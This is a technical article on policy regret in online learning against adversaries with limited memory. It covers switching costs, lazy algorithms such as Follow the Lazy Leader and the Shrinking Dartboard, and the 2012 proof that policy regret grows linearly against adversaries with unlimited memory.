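# Policy regret against adversaries with limited memory, and the T^{2/3} rate for bandits with switching costs

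## Regret when the adversary reacts to past actions

Policy regret measures how well an online learning algorithm performs in an environment that reacts to the algorithm's past actions. Online learning algorithms make decisions in sequence and learn from the results as they go. They are usually judged by their regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action it could have repeated throughout. If the environment doesn't react to the algorithm, the second total is unambiguous. If it does react, the second total depends on whether one includes the reactions that repeating the single action would have provoked. Policy regret includes them, unlike the older, standard measure of regret.

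Many environments react to past actions. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a website whose users get used to a new layout and come to dislike the old one, and a seller whose discount attracts new buyers, who grow to like the product and recommend it to others, so that more people will later pay full price. Bidders in a repeated auction also change their behavior as they become familiar with the seller's algorithm. In all these settings, the best action today depends on the algorithm's earlier actions.

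Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) named policy regret and argued for its use in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, although Merhav and colleagues had already bounded the same quantity in 2002. Most research since then has studied how fast policy regret must grow with the number of rounds, T. When losses depend on only a limited number of recent actions, the rate is usually about T^{2/3}, noticeably worse than the √T rate in the ordinary theory.

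### The game

A learning algorithm, called the learner, faces an adversary for T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round the learner picks one of k actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and it tries to keep its total loss low. The adversary is whatever sets the losses, such as a stock market, a crowd of users or an actual opponent. The term means that a guarantee has to hold however the losses are set, even maliciously, but the adversary need not be hostile.

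The feedback the learner gets after each round matters a great deal. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler learns what the machine they played paid and nothing about the others. Under full information, the learner also sees the loss that every other action would have incurred in that round. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor who holds one stock at a time but can see the closing price of all of them.

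To let losses depend on the past, Arora and colleagues write the loss in round t as f_t(x_1, ..., x_t), a function of every action up to and including the current one. The adversary fixes all T functions before play begins, but it can still react to the learner's past actions because each function specifies a loss for every possible sequence of actions. The learner sees only the resulting losses, not the functions themselves.

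Even with full information, the learner sees f_t(X_1, ..., X_{t−1}, x) for every action x, where X_1, ..., X_{t−1} are the actions it actually took. This tells it the loss each action would give in round t after its real past, but not the losses after a different past, which policy regret depends on.

The learner also has to randomize. If the learner is deterministic and there are two actions, an adversary can simulate the algorithm and assign loss 1 to the action it will choose next and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T. The total losses of the two actions add up to T, so one of them is at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. This holds even if the adversary must fix all the losses in advance, because it can simulate the whole game beforehand. Randomizing prevents the adversary from predicting the current action, and from here on "loss" and "regret" mean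 averages over the learner's random draws.

### How much the adversary remembers

The weakest adversary is oblivious, meaning that f_t depends on the current action x_t but not on earlier actions. The single-stock investor faces an oblivious market if the trades are too small to move prices.

Now suppose each trade carries a fixed commission. The loss is then an oblivious part, ℓ_t(x_t), plus 1 whenever x_t differs from x_{t−1}. This is an oblivious adversary with switching costs. (Losses can now reach 2, but halving them all restores the maximum of 1 and doesn't change any growth rate.) The adversary has a memory of 1 because the commission depends on the previous action, but only through whether it differs from the current one. With a general adversary of memory 1, the current loss can depend on the previous action in any way.

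If the adversary has memory m, the loss in each round can depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary is the case m = 0. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also treat delayed feedback as a case of limited memory, because when losses arrive m rounds late, the loss in each round depends on the action taken m rounds earlier. Arora and colleagues proved that against an adversary with unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T.

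*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything but caps the total size of its reactions at about √T. Neither this cap nor a limit on memory implies the other. A switching-cost adversary has the shortest nonzero memory, but its losses can jump by a full unit from one round to the next, which may break the cap.

### Two definitions of regret

Let y be the fixed action used for comparison. With sums running over rounds 1 to T and E standing for the average over the learner's randomness, the two measures are:

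standard regret = max over y of E( Σ f_t(X_1, ..., X_t) − Σ f_t(X_1, ..., X_{t−1}, y) )

policy regret = E( Σ f_t(X_1, ..., X_t) ) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, ..., y)

Both formulas use the learner's actual loss, but they compare it with losses computed from different histories. Standard regret (also called external regret) keeps the learner's actual past actions and replaces only the current action with y, separately in each round, so the adversary still reacts to what the learner really did. Arora and colleagues call this peculiar, because the learner would have to play y in secret while the adversary responded to something else. Policy regret replays the game from the start with y in every round and lets the adversary respond to that. The two formulas give the same number against an oblivious adversary, because the history has no effect on the losses it assigns.

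With switching costs, standard regret can penalize a fixed action for switches it never made. Suppose two actions have no loss of their own, each switch adds a loss of 1, and a learner alternates between A and B for 1,000 rounds, starting with A. The learner's total loss is 999. Always playing A would have given a loss of 0, so policy regret is 999. In the standard comparison, however, "always A" incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the learner played B, for a total of 499, and "always B" similarly totals 500. Standard regret uses the smaller total, so it is 999 − 499 = 500.

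A more serious problem is that a learner can lower its standard regret by raising the loss of the alternatives instead of reducing its own. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". It finds an action after which the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. If the algorithm keeps playing that action, its regret stops growing because every alternative has the same loss.

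Researchers have mostly accepted this criticism, including those who work with the standard measure. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's widely used survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), calls the interpretation of regret "ambiguous" once the adversary reacts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the newer definition to games with hidden states, where the adversary responds to the learner's last m strategies, and treats the standard definition as inadequate for these games.

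### An example with two actions

A game with two actions, C ("cooperate") and D ("defect"), illustrates the gap between the measures. The loss in each round is 0.2, minus 0.2 if the current action is D, plus 0.6 if the previous action was D. Round 1 has no previous action, so the 0.6 is not added there.

| | C now | D now |
|---|---|---|
| C in the previous round (or round 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| D in the previous round | 0.8 | 0.6 |

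In either row, D gives a loss 0.2 lower. But each D also adds 0.6 to the next round's loss, for a net increase of 0.4. The adversary has a memory of 1 and acts much like an opponent who punishes a defection once and then forgets it.

Suppose the learner plays D for 1,000 rounds. It loses 0 in round 1 and 0.6 in each of the other 999 rounds, a total of 599.4. Standard regret compares this total with the loss from playing C in each round while the history remains all D. That loss is 0.2 in round 1 and 0.8 in each later round, or 0.2 + 999 × 0.8 = 799.4. D is therefore the best fixed action, and standard regret is 599.4 − 599.4 = 0. Policy regret uses the loss the learner would have had if it had actually played C throughout. No penalty would have applied, so the loss would have been 1,000 × 0.2 = 200, and policy regret is 599.4 − 200 = 399.4.

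A learner that always plays C loses 200. Always playing D would have lost 599.4, so C is the best fixed action and policy regret is 200 − 200 = 0. In the learner's actual history, however, every round follows a C, so switching to D in any one of the thousand rounds would lose 0 in that round. Standard regret adds up these losses for D, which gives 200 − 0 = 200.

| Learner | Own loss | Standard comparison | Standard regret | Policy comparison | Policy regret |
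|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | 599.4 | 599.4 (D) | 0 | 200 (C) | 399.4 |
| Always C | 200 | 0 (D) | 200 | 200 (C) | 0 |

The constant defector has zero standard regret, even though it loses three times as much as the steady cooperator. Full information would not have helped it. In every round after the first, it would see a loss of 0.8 for C against 0.6 for its own action, and it would never see the loss of 0.2 that a steady cooperator incurs.

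Learners that mix the actions fall between these extremes. If a learner plays C in n of the 1,000 rounds, its standard regret is exactly 0.2 × n, because D's loss is 0.2 lower than C's after any history. Steady cooperation has a total loss of 200, and each D adds 0.4 to that total, except that a D in the last round goes unpunished. Policy regret is therefore 0.4 × (1,000 − n), less 0.6 if the game ends on D. Twice the standard regret plus the policy regret is always 400 or 399.4, so no learner can make both small in this game.

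### Growth rates and the square-root benchmark

Most results about regret describe how it grows with T. Regret is O(√T) if it stays below some constant times √T for all large T, Ω(√T) if it stays above some positive constant times √T, and Θ(√T) if both hold. A tilde (Õ, Ω̃, Θ̃) means that logarithmic factors are ignored. A lower bound for a class of adversaries means that, for every learner, some adversary in the class forces at least that much regret. The minimax regret of the class is the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee against all of its members.

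Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round then tends to zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as the comparison. The exponent determines how long this takes. Ignoring constants, the average falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with √T regret, and after a million rounds with T^{2/3} regret.

Two algorithms made √T regret the standard. Hedge, which is for the full-information setting, gives each action an initial weight of 1 and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies every weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that action's loss, so actions with higher losses become less likely to be picked. With ε = √(ln k / 2T), the textbook's bound on its regret is 2√2 × √(T ln k), or about 74 for k = 2 actions and T = 1,000 rounds.

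EXP3 adapts the idea to bandit feedback, where most losses stay hidden. It divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it had picked that action, and it counts the unseen losses as zero. An action with probability 0.1 and loss 0.5 then registers a loss of 5 one time in ten, which averages out to the true 0.5. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, give a compact current statement: multiply the weight of the chosen action by exp(−η × estimated loss), with η = √(2 ln k / kT), and regret is at most √(2Tk ln k). For two actions and 1,000 rounds that is about 53. (It is lower than the Hedge figure only because the textbook's analysis of Hedge is looser; seeing less is no advantage.)

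No learner can do much better, even against an oblivious adversary that sets losses by tossing coins. Suppose every action loses with probability one half except one, which loses less often by a margin of about √(k/T). Trying an action only T/k times does not provide enough data to detect a margin that small. The learner therefore misses the good action much of the time, and losing about √(k/T) per round over T rounds gives regret of order √(kT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a lower bound of √(kT)/20 along these lines. The √T in the full-information bound cannot be improved either. Minimax regret against an oblivious adversary therefore grows as √T under both kinds of feedback, and researchers compare the rates in harder settings with this one.

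### What a bound "against adaptive adversaries" covers

The textbook proves its Hedge bound for an adaptive adversary, whose losses may depend on the learner's past actions. Sato and Ito also let the losses depend on the history. Both bounds apply to standard regret and don't guarantee low policy regret, as the game of C and D shows.

Suppose Hedge runs on this example for 1,000 rounds with the textbook's ε, which is about 0.0186. In each round, D's loss is 0.2 lower than C's, so the weight of C shrinks steadily relative to that of D. On average, the algorithm plays C in about 179 rounds and D in about 821. Its standard regret is about 36, within the guarantee of 74. Its total loss is about 528, while cooperating in every round would give a loss of 200, so its policy regret is about 328. Over longer horizons, the share of C goes to zero and policy regret approaches 0.4 per round.

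We can bound EXP3's policy regret from below without a simulation. Its regret bound guarantees that standard regret is at most 52.7, and policy regret plus twice the standard regret is at least 399.4, so policy regret must be at least 294. The guarantee of low standard regret therefore forces high policy regret here, and research since 2018 has found the same conflict between the two well beyond this example.

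This difference in definitions explains how two seemingly contradictory results can both hold. Auer and colleagues, who introduced EXP3 in 2002, extended it to adaptive adversaries with regret of order √T, while regret against an unrestricted adaptive adversary must grow in proportion to T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the two statements define regret differently, and warn that readers can easily misunderstand the older results. The difference can be hard to spot because many papers write the loss of action x in round t as ℓ_t(x), where only the subscript reflects the dependence on history. Comparing against the smallest value of Σ ℓ_t(x) then holds the adversary's reactions fixed, even if the paper describes the adversary as adaptive.

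*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a method by which a language model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback when to answer "I don't know". The questions may depend on the model's earlier answers, but the regret bound, of order √T, is for standard regret. That is enough for the paper's main purpose, which is to limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, because this limit follows from regret on the questions actually asked. The bound does not show whether using a stricter threshold from the start would have drawn easier questions. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), in which the adversary responds to interventions after a delay, states more explicitly than most papers that its bound concerns standard regret, and cites the impossibility of sublinear policy regret against an adversary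 with unlimited memory.

There are other good reasons to keep proving such bounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that they have their usual interpretation whenever the learner's actions barely affect the total cost of the best action. They are also used in other proofs. For example, EXP3 passes loss estimates to a Hedge-like core, and these estimates depend on the core's earlier choices, so the core faces an adaptive adversary even when EXP3 faces an oblivious one. They are also needed in game theory, because an equilibrium requires that no player gain by deviating while the others play as before.

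The same distinction applies to the lower bounds for switching costs under bandit feedback. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) traces them from the T^{2/3} bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, which needed losses that could drift outside any fixed range, to the proof by Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. EXP3 still meets its √T guarantee against these adversaries after rescaling, because standard regret adds a switching cost to the fixed action's loss whenever that action differs from the learner's previous one. The T^{2/3} bounds are for policy regret, in which the fixed action is played in every round and so incurs no switching costs.

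## 2002 to 2010: learning methods that change action rarely

Hedge draws a fresh action in every round. When two actions are about equally good, it changes action in about half of all rounds, so if each change adds 1 to the loss, the changes add about 500,000 over a million rounds. If the adversary has a memory, each change can also raise the losses in the next few rounds. Between 2002 and 2010, before the term "policy regret" existed, several research groups found ways to learn while changing action much less often.

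### Loss functions with memory

In *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002) approached the problem from information theory, motivated by actions with long-term effects and actions with switching costs. In each round, the learner acts and then sees the next observation in an arbitrary sequence. The loss is a known function of that observation and the learner's current and recent actions. The learner competes with a finite set of experts, which can be any strategies that recommend an action in each round. The simplest experts always recommend the same action.

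Because the loss function is known, the learner can calculate what each expert would have lost by following its own advice from the start. Policy regret uses the same comparison, although, as Arora and colleagues remark, the 2002 paper does not explicitly state what is wrong with the standard comparison.

As Anava, Hazan and Mannor describe it in *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory*, the method divides the game into about T^{2/3} equal blocks, and the learner keeps the same decision throughout each block. The learner chooses that decision at the start of the block by exponential weighting, as in Hedge.

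The T^{2/3} rate comes from balancing two sources of loss. Each block lasts τ rounds, so there are T/τ blocks, and the experts are fixed actions.

- The learner makes only T/τ decisions, each with up to τ at stake. Exponential weighting has regret of order √J over J decisions with losses up to 1, so here the regret is of order τ × √(T/τ) = √(Tτ).
- In the first m rounds of a block, the loss may still depend on the action from the block before. This adds at most m per block, or mT/τ in total. In the rest of the block, an adversary with memory m can only react to the current action, and the losses are the same as if the learner had played it all along.

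Longer blocks increase the first source of regret and reduce the second. For a fixed m, the two balance when τ is about T^{1/3}, and both are then of order T^{2/3}. Ignoring constants, a game of a million rounds with m = 1 would use 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds, and each source would add about 10,000 to the regret. Against an adversary without memory, the regret would be about 1,000.

Merhav and colleagues also let the learner compete with finite-state strategies, which have a fixed number of internal states and choose each action according to the current state. They found that when losses depend on past actions, a randomized strategy can do better than every deterministic strategy with the same number of states. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the current action repeats the previous one, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic strategy with one state always plays the same action, so it loses 1 in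 every round after the first. A one-state strategy that tosses a fair coin between two actions loses only 0.5 per round on average. If losses depended only on the current action, randomizing could not help, because the expected loss would be an average of the actions' separate losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Merhav and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the infinite family of randomized finite-state strategies, which raises the bound only slightly, to order T^{2/3} × (ln T)^{1/3}.

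### Experts in reactive environments

Pucci de Farias and Megiddo (2006), in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments*, gave up regret as the measure of performance. They had first presented the idea at conferences. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003) points out that the usual guarantees for combining experts hold the sequence of environment states fixed, which makes little sense if actions influence those states. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004) adds that the "value" of an expert has no obvious meaning in such an environment.

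Their answer is to follow an expert for a stretch of consecutive rounds and judge it by its average result over the stretch. The learner uses some stretches to try out experts and others to follow the one with the best record. The game of C and D from the previous section shows why the length of a stretch matters. If the learner switches to a new action and keeps it for n rounds, its average loss over those rounds is 0.2 + 0.6/n for C and 0.6 − 0.6/n for D.

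| Length of stretch | Average loss of C, after D | Average loss of D, after C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.206 | 0.594 |

A learner that judges each action by one or two rounds prefers D, but one that judges by four or more rounds prefers C, which is the better action to play throughout.

This works only if the effects of the learner's earlier actions wear off. According to Arora and colleagues, the analysis assumes that at any point in the game, the learner can estimate the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough. The game of C and D satisfies this assumption. An opponent who never forgives a single D violates it, because after a D, the learner can't use its losses from C in round 500 to estimate what it would have lost by playing C from round 1.

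The assumption also excludes some adversaries that pose no difficulty in the ordinary theory. For example, if an oblivious adversary gives an action a loss of 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second, a learner cannot estimate the action's average loss of 0.5 from any single stretch. An environment can satisfy the assumption without a strict limit on its memory, as long as the effects of old actions fade over time.

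The guarantee is asymptotic. In the long run the learner does as well as the best available expert, but the guarantee doesn't specify how soon. A learner that loses T/ln T more than the best expert would qualify, since its excess loss per round tends to zero. After a million rounds its total excess loss would be about 72,000, compared with 10,000 for T^{2/3}. Because the result gives no rate and makes a different assumption about the environment, it is hard to rank against regret bounds. It has one advantage over the 2002 method: the learner needs to observe only the results of its own actions.

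### Follow the Lazy Leader

If the adversary's only reaction is a fixed switching cost for each change of action, a learner with full information can achieve a much better rate than it would by playing in blocks. When an oblivious adversary fixes the underlying losses in advance, the learner's expected loss in a round, excluding switching costs, depends only on the probability of each action in that round. The learner can therefore keep the probabilities of a good method but reuse earlier draws, instead of drawing independently each round, so that its action seldom changes.

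Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, did this for Follow the Perturbed Leader. The naive version always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose action A loses 0 and action B loses 0.5 in round 1, and from then on A loses 1 in every even round and B loses 1 in every odd round. A leads after round 1, so the learner picks it and loses 1 in round 2. B then leads, so the learner switches to B and loses 1 in round 3, and the pattern repeats. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, about twice as much in total as it would lose by always playing either action.

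To prevent this, Follow the Perturbed Leader adds a random number between 0 and some width w to each action's total before comparing them, with new random numbers in every round. Its regret for k actions is at most w + kT/w. The first term arises because the random numbers can make an action look better than one whose total is up to w lower. The second arises because the learner doesn't know the current round's losses. If it could include them in the totals, its regret would be at most w. One round moves each total by at most 1, so leaving out the current losses changes the distribution of the perturbed totals by a fraction of at most k/w.

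Follow the Lazy Leader produces the same probabilities with far fewer draws:

1. Before the game, the learner draws one random number p between 0 and w for each action. It marks the points p, p + w, p + 2w and so on along a number line.
2. In each round, it finds the one marked point that lies between the action's current total and that total plus w. This point serves as the perturbed total.
3. It picks the action whose perturbed total is lowest.

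For example, with w = 100 and p = 37, the perturbed total is 37 until the action's real total passes 37, then jumps to 137. In each round, the marked point is equally likely to be anywhere in the window, as if the learner had just drawn it. But it moves only when the real total passes it, which happens with probability at most 1/w per round. With k actions, the probability that any point moves is at most k/w, and if none moves, the learner repeats its action.

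The expected number of switches is therefore at most kT/w. If each switch adds 1 to the regret, total regret is at most w + 2kT/w. This bound is smallest at w = √(2kT), where it equals 2√(2kT). For two actions and a million rounds, w is 2,000, the learner switches at most 1,000 times on average, and its total regret is at most 4,000. The bound grows as √T, the same rate as without switching costs.

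The authors wanted to save computation as well as movement costs. One of their examples is a search tree that a program rearranges as it learns which items people look up most. Finding the best tree for n items takes about n² steps, which is too slow to do before every lookup. Over T lookups, the lazy method rearranges the tree only about √(nT) times in expectation, or 10,000 times for 100 items and a million lookups.

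They also describe an even simpler scheme, in which the learner draws a random head start for each action once, from an exponential distribution with mean 1/ε, and keeps it for the whole game. If an exponential variable exceeds a given value, the excess has the same distribution whatever that value is. As a result, a leader that loses c in a round gives up the lead with probability at most εc, however large a head start it needed to lead. The expected number of switches is then at most ε times the learner's total loss, and regret before switching charges is at most that amount plus (ln k)/ε. With a suitable ε, total regret grows as √(T ln k), so a large number of actions increases regret much less.

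### The Shrinking Dartboard

*Regret Minimization for Online Buffering Problems Using the Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, 2010) did the same for the weights that Hedge uses. Its method can be pictured as a dartboard with one sector of area 1 for each action. The learner throws a dart and plays the action whose sector it hits. After each round, the area of each sector is multiplied by (1 − η) raised to the power of that action's loss. If the dart is still inside its sector, the learner keeps its action. Otherwise it throws a new dart at the remaining area of the whole board.

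Take two actions, η = 0.1, and a first round in which A loses 1 and B loses 0. The sectors now have areas 0.9 and 1, so Hedge would play A next with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474. The dartboard gives the same probability. The dart hit A and is still inside its sector with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With probability 0.05 the dart is now outside both sectors, and the learner throws a new one that hits A with probability 0.474, which adds 0.024. The dartboard learner switches actions with probability about 0.026, while independent draws would switch half the time.

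The same calculation works in every round. Let w be the area of one sector after shrinking, and let W and W′ be the areas of the whole board before and after shrinking. The chance that the old dart is still good and in this sector is w/W. The chance of a new throw is (W − W′)/W, and a new dart hits this sector with probability w/W′. The total probability that the dart is in this sector is w/W + (W − W′)/W × w/W′ = w/W′, which is Hedge's probability.

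The number of switches is bounded because the board can lose only a limited amount of area. The board starts with area k, and the probability of a new throw in each round equals the fraction of the board lost in that round. At the end, the board still has area at least (1 − η)^L, because the best action's sector alone has that area, where L is that action's total loss. This limits the sum of the fractions lost, so for η up to 1/2, the expected number of new throws is at most 2ηL + ln k. Hedge's own regret is at most ηL + (ln k)/η, and L is at most T. If each switch adds 1 to the learner's loss, the total regret is therefore at most 3ηT + (ln k)/η + ln k, and choosing η = √(ln k / 3T) makes this about 2√(3T ln k). For two actions and a million rounds, the learner switches at most 962 times on average, and its regret including switches is below 2,900.

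Geulen and colleagues studied switching costs that are more complex than a fixed charge. Their learner buys a commodity at changing prices and stores it in a limited buffer, as a hybrid car stores energy in its battery. Each expert is a purchasing strategy with its own simulated buffer. In one of their examples, the price alternates between 0 and 1, and two experts buy only when the price is 0, but at different times. Neither expert pays anything. A learner that picks between them independently in each step sometimes misses every free purchase and runs out. It loses at least 1/32 on average for every four steps, so its regret grows in proportion to T. With the dartboard, each change of expert costs at most B, the size of the buffer, and regret is of order √(BT ln N) for N experts. They prove that no learner can improve on this order.

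The argument applies beyond buffers, whenever the learner can see what each expert would have lost on its own and changing experts has only limited after-effects. In the setting of Merhav and colleagues, where the loss function is known, a switch affects at most m later rounds, so the dartboard would give a rate of √T there too. Full information as defined in the previous section is weaker, because the learner sees what alternative actions would have lost only when they follow the past actions it actually took. For that case, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later proved that a general adversary with a short memory can force regret of order T^{2/3}.

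Both lazy methods require the adversary to fix its underlying losses in advance. An adversary that could adapt those losses to the learner's actions might work out the hidden random numbers in Follow the Lazy Leader, or raise the loss of whichever action the learner is currently holding. Lazy learners lack the protection that fresh random draws in every round would give. Switching costs alone do not cause this problem, because they depend on the learner's actions in a fixed and known way.

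### What remained open for bandits

Both methods also use the loss of every action in every round, to move the totals or to shrink the sectors. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. EXP3 estimates the losses of all the actions, but its estimates are right on average only because it draws its action afresh in every round. A lazy learner mostly repeats its previous action, so the same estimates no longer work, and while it stays with one action it learns nothing about the others.

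There was some evidence that rare switching need not be a handicap. When each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, on the order of ln T switches are enough to keep regret to order ln T, as work from 1988 onward had shown, according to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. But this is weak evidence about losses chosen by an adversary. For those, Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that repeating each chosen action for a block of rounds guarantees regret of order T^{2/3}, even with bandit feedback, while the best lower bound at the time was still √T. The two rates differ by a factor of ten over a million rounds, and nobody yet knew whether a learner that sees only its own loss could achieve √T.

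## The 2012 impossibility result for unlimited memory

The methods of 2002 to 2010 all rely on some limit on how the environment reacts. Arora and colleagues proved that some such limit is necessary, because for every learner there is an adversary with unlimited memory that forces policy regret to grow in proportion to T.

### The proof

Let y be any action that the learner's algorithm has a positive probability p of playing in round 1. In that round, the adversary gives every action a loss of 0. From round 2 on, it gives every action a loss of 1 if the learner played y in round 1, and 0 otherwise.

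With probability p, the learner opens with y and loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its expected loss is p(T − 1). Any fixed action other than y would have lost nothing at all, which makes the policy regret p(T − 1) as well. (The paper gives pT, which is exact if y also has a loss of 1 in round 1.)

The adversary's best choice of y is the learner's most likely first action. The probabilities of the k possible first actions add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/k, and policy regret is at least (T − 1)/k. For a fixed number of actions, this bound grows linearly with T.

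Standard regret is zero throughout. After any given history, all actions have the same loss in the current round, so replacing the current action changes nothing. A learner that plays y first and incurs a total loss of 999 over 1,000 rounds still has zero standard regret.

### A larger constant

A small change to the paper's construction gives a larger bound, though this variant is not in the paper. Let z be the action that the learner is least likely to play first, and make z the only safe opening instead of having only one bad opening. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 0 if the learner opened with z and 1 otherwise. The learner opens with z with probability at most 1/k, so its expected loss is at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1). Always playing z would have lost nothing, so policy regret has the same lower bound.

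With two actions and 1,000 rounds, this is 499.5, the same as the original bound of (T − 1)/k. With ten actions, it is 899.1, while the original bound is 99.9.

The adversary doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. If it draws the safe action uniformly at random before the game, every learner plays that action first with probability 1/k, and the average policy regret is again (1 − 1/k)(T − 1).

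A learner can nearly match this lower bound by picking one action uniformly at random and repeating it for the whole game. Its expected loss is the average of the k fixed actions' total losses. One of these totals is the smallest, and the others exceed it by at most T, so the learner's policy regret is at most (1 − 1/k)T. The two bounds differ by less than 1, so against an adversary with unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee much less policy regret than one that ignores all feedback.

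### An adversary that copies EXP3

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary designed specifically for EXP3. EXP3 calculates its probabilities by a fixed rule, so the adversary can run the same calculation and set each action's loss equal to its current probability. If EXP3 plays A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, their losses are 0.7 and 0.3.

EXP3's expected loss in that round is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With k actions, the sum of the squared probabilities is always at least 1/k, or 0.5 for two actions, so EXP3's expected loss over the game is at least T/k. Its updates keep pulling the probabilities toward equality. EXP3 estimates the chosen action's loss by dividing the loss by the action's probability. That estimate is always 1 here, so each choice shrinks the chosen action's weight by the same factor. EXP3 chooses the likelier action more often, so that action's weight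 tends to shrink faster.

Suppose the learner had played A in every round. The adversary would still calculate EXP3's probabilities, but from a history containing only A. The weight of A would shrink in every round while the weight of B stayed the same, so the probability of A, and therefore the loss, would fall toward zero. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and the value of η given by Sato and Ito, the loss of A starts at 0.5 and is about 0.07 after 100 rounds. The total over all 1,000 rounds is about 27. EXP3 loses at least 500, so its policy regret is at least about 473. The total loss from always playing A grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, while EXP3's total loss grows as T.

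This adversary defeats EXP3 but not every learner. A learner that picks either action and stays with it does well, and it can start doing so at any point in the game. If it stays with whichever action is less likely at that moment, its total loss from then on is at most about 27. In Arora and colleagues' proof, by contrast, a learner that has made the wrong opening cannot reduce its losses.

### Why a better learner does not help

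The proof works because one early action has permanent consequences and nothing warns the learner about them. This is why the usual remedies fail.

This adversary reacts to the opening after the learner has made it, so the learner gains nothing from being unpredictable. Randomizing the opening lowers the chance of any particular mistake, but when only one opening is safe, the learner still makes a mistake with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

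More computing power doesn't help either, because the learner has no data to process before round 1 and its choices after round 1 don't affect its losses. After a bad first action, a learner with full information would see only that every action now has a loss of 1, and even learning the adversary's entire rule at that point wouldn't reduce its losses.

A warning would have to reach the learner from outside the game, before it makes the mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can achieve sublinear regret despite irreversible mistakes by consulting a mentor.

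### Environments that allow recovery

If permanent consequences are the problem, learning should be possible where mistakes are reversible. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, had already worked out how reversible they need to be. Their environments give rewards instead of losses, and each reward can depend on the whole history and on chance. The learner knows only that its environment belongs to a known countable list. It tries to match the best long-run average reward that any strategy could achieve, which is at least as demanding as matching the best fixed action.

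An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, the learner can still reach the same long-run average reward as if it had acted optimally from the start. The adversary in Arora and colleagues' proof fails this test after a single action. For any countable list of recoverable environments, there is a strategy whose average reward in each of them comes arbitrarily close to the best possible infinitely often, though it may fall far below in between.

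To stay close to the best average, the learner must also be able to recover quickly. After k bad actions, the reward it gives up while catching up must be a vanishing fraction of k. Ryabko and Hutter call environments value-stable if they meet this condition, together with a technical one on how reliably average rewards settle down. For any countable list of value-stable environments, a single strategy achieves the best long-run average in all of them. When there is no randomness, it works roughly as follows:

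1. The learner acts as if it were in the first environment on the list that fits its experience so far.
2. From time to time, it tests an environment that would offer a higher average, by acting optimally for that one.
3. If the rewards don't match, it rules that environment out. Fast recovery keeps the cost of these tests small.

An example with two actions shows why slow recovery isn't enough. Action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b always gives 0. In the others, b gives 2, but only once the learner has played a at least s times and has played b more times in a row than it has played a in total, where s differs between environments. A learner that has played action a 1,000 times must play b more than 1,000 times in a row to find out whether b gives 2. If it doesn't, s may be larger than 1,000, so the learner has to keep running longer and longer tests. In the environment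 where b always gives 0, each test lowers the average reward to 1/2 or less, although always playing a would give 1. A learner that stops testing could miss an average reward of 2.

Arora and colleagues point out that limited memory has much the same effect as fast recovery, because a mistake stops affecting the losses after m rounds. But Ryabko and Hutter's guarantee has no rate, and their strategy is not practical to compute. Their guarantee also applies to a countable list of environments, which can't contain every possible sequence of losses, while bounds on policy regret have to hold for all of them. Ryabko and Hutter show that for some uncountable classes no strategy works, even though every environment in the class is value-stable.

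For environments that don't allow recovery, Ryabko and Hutter prove the weaker result that, under similar conditions, the learner can secure the average reward still available after the worst possible start. In the impossibility proof, the worst start leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, so this guarantee is trivial there.

### Memory that grows with the horizon

An adversary with limited memory can also force linear regret if its memory m is a fixed fraction of T. Suppose that, as before, it makes only one first action safe, but it assigns zero loss after round m + 1, when it can no longer recall that action. By the same argument, policy regret is at least (1 − 1/k)m. In a game of a million rounds with two actions and a memory of 100,000 rounds, this bound is 50,000.

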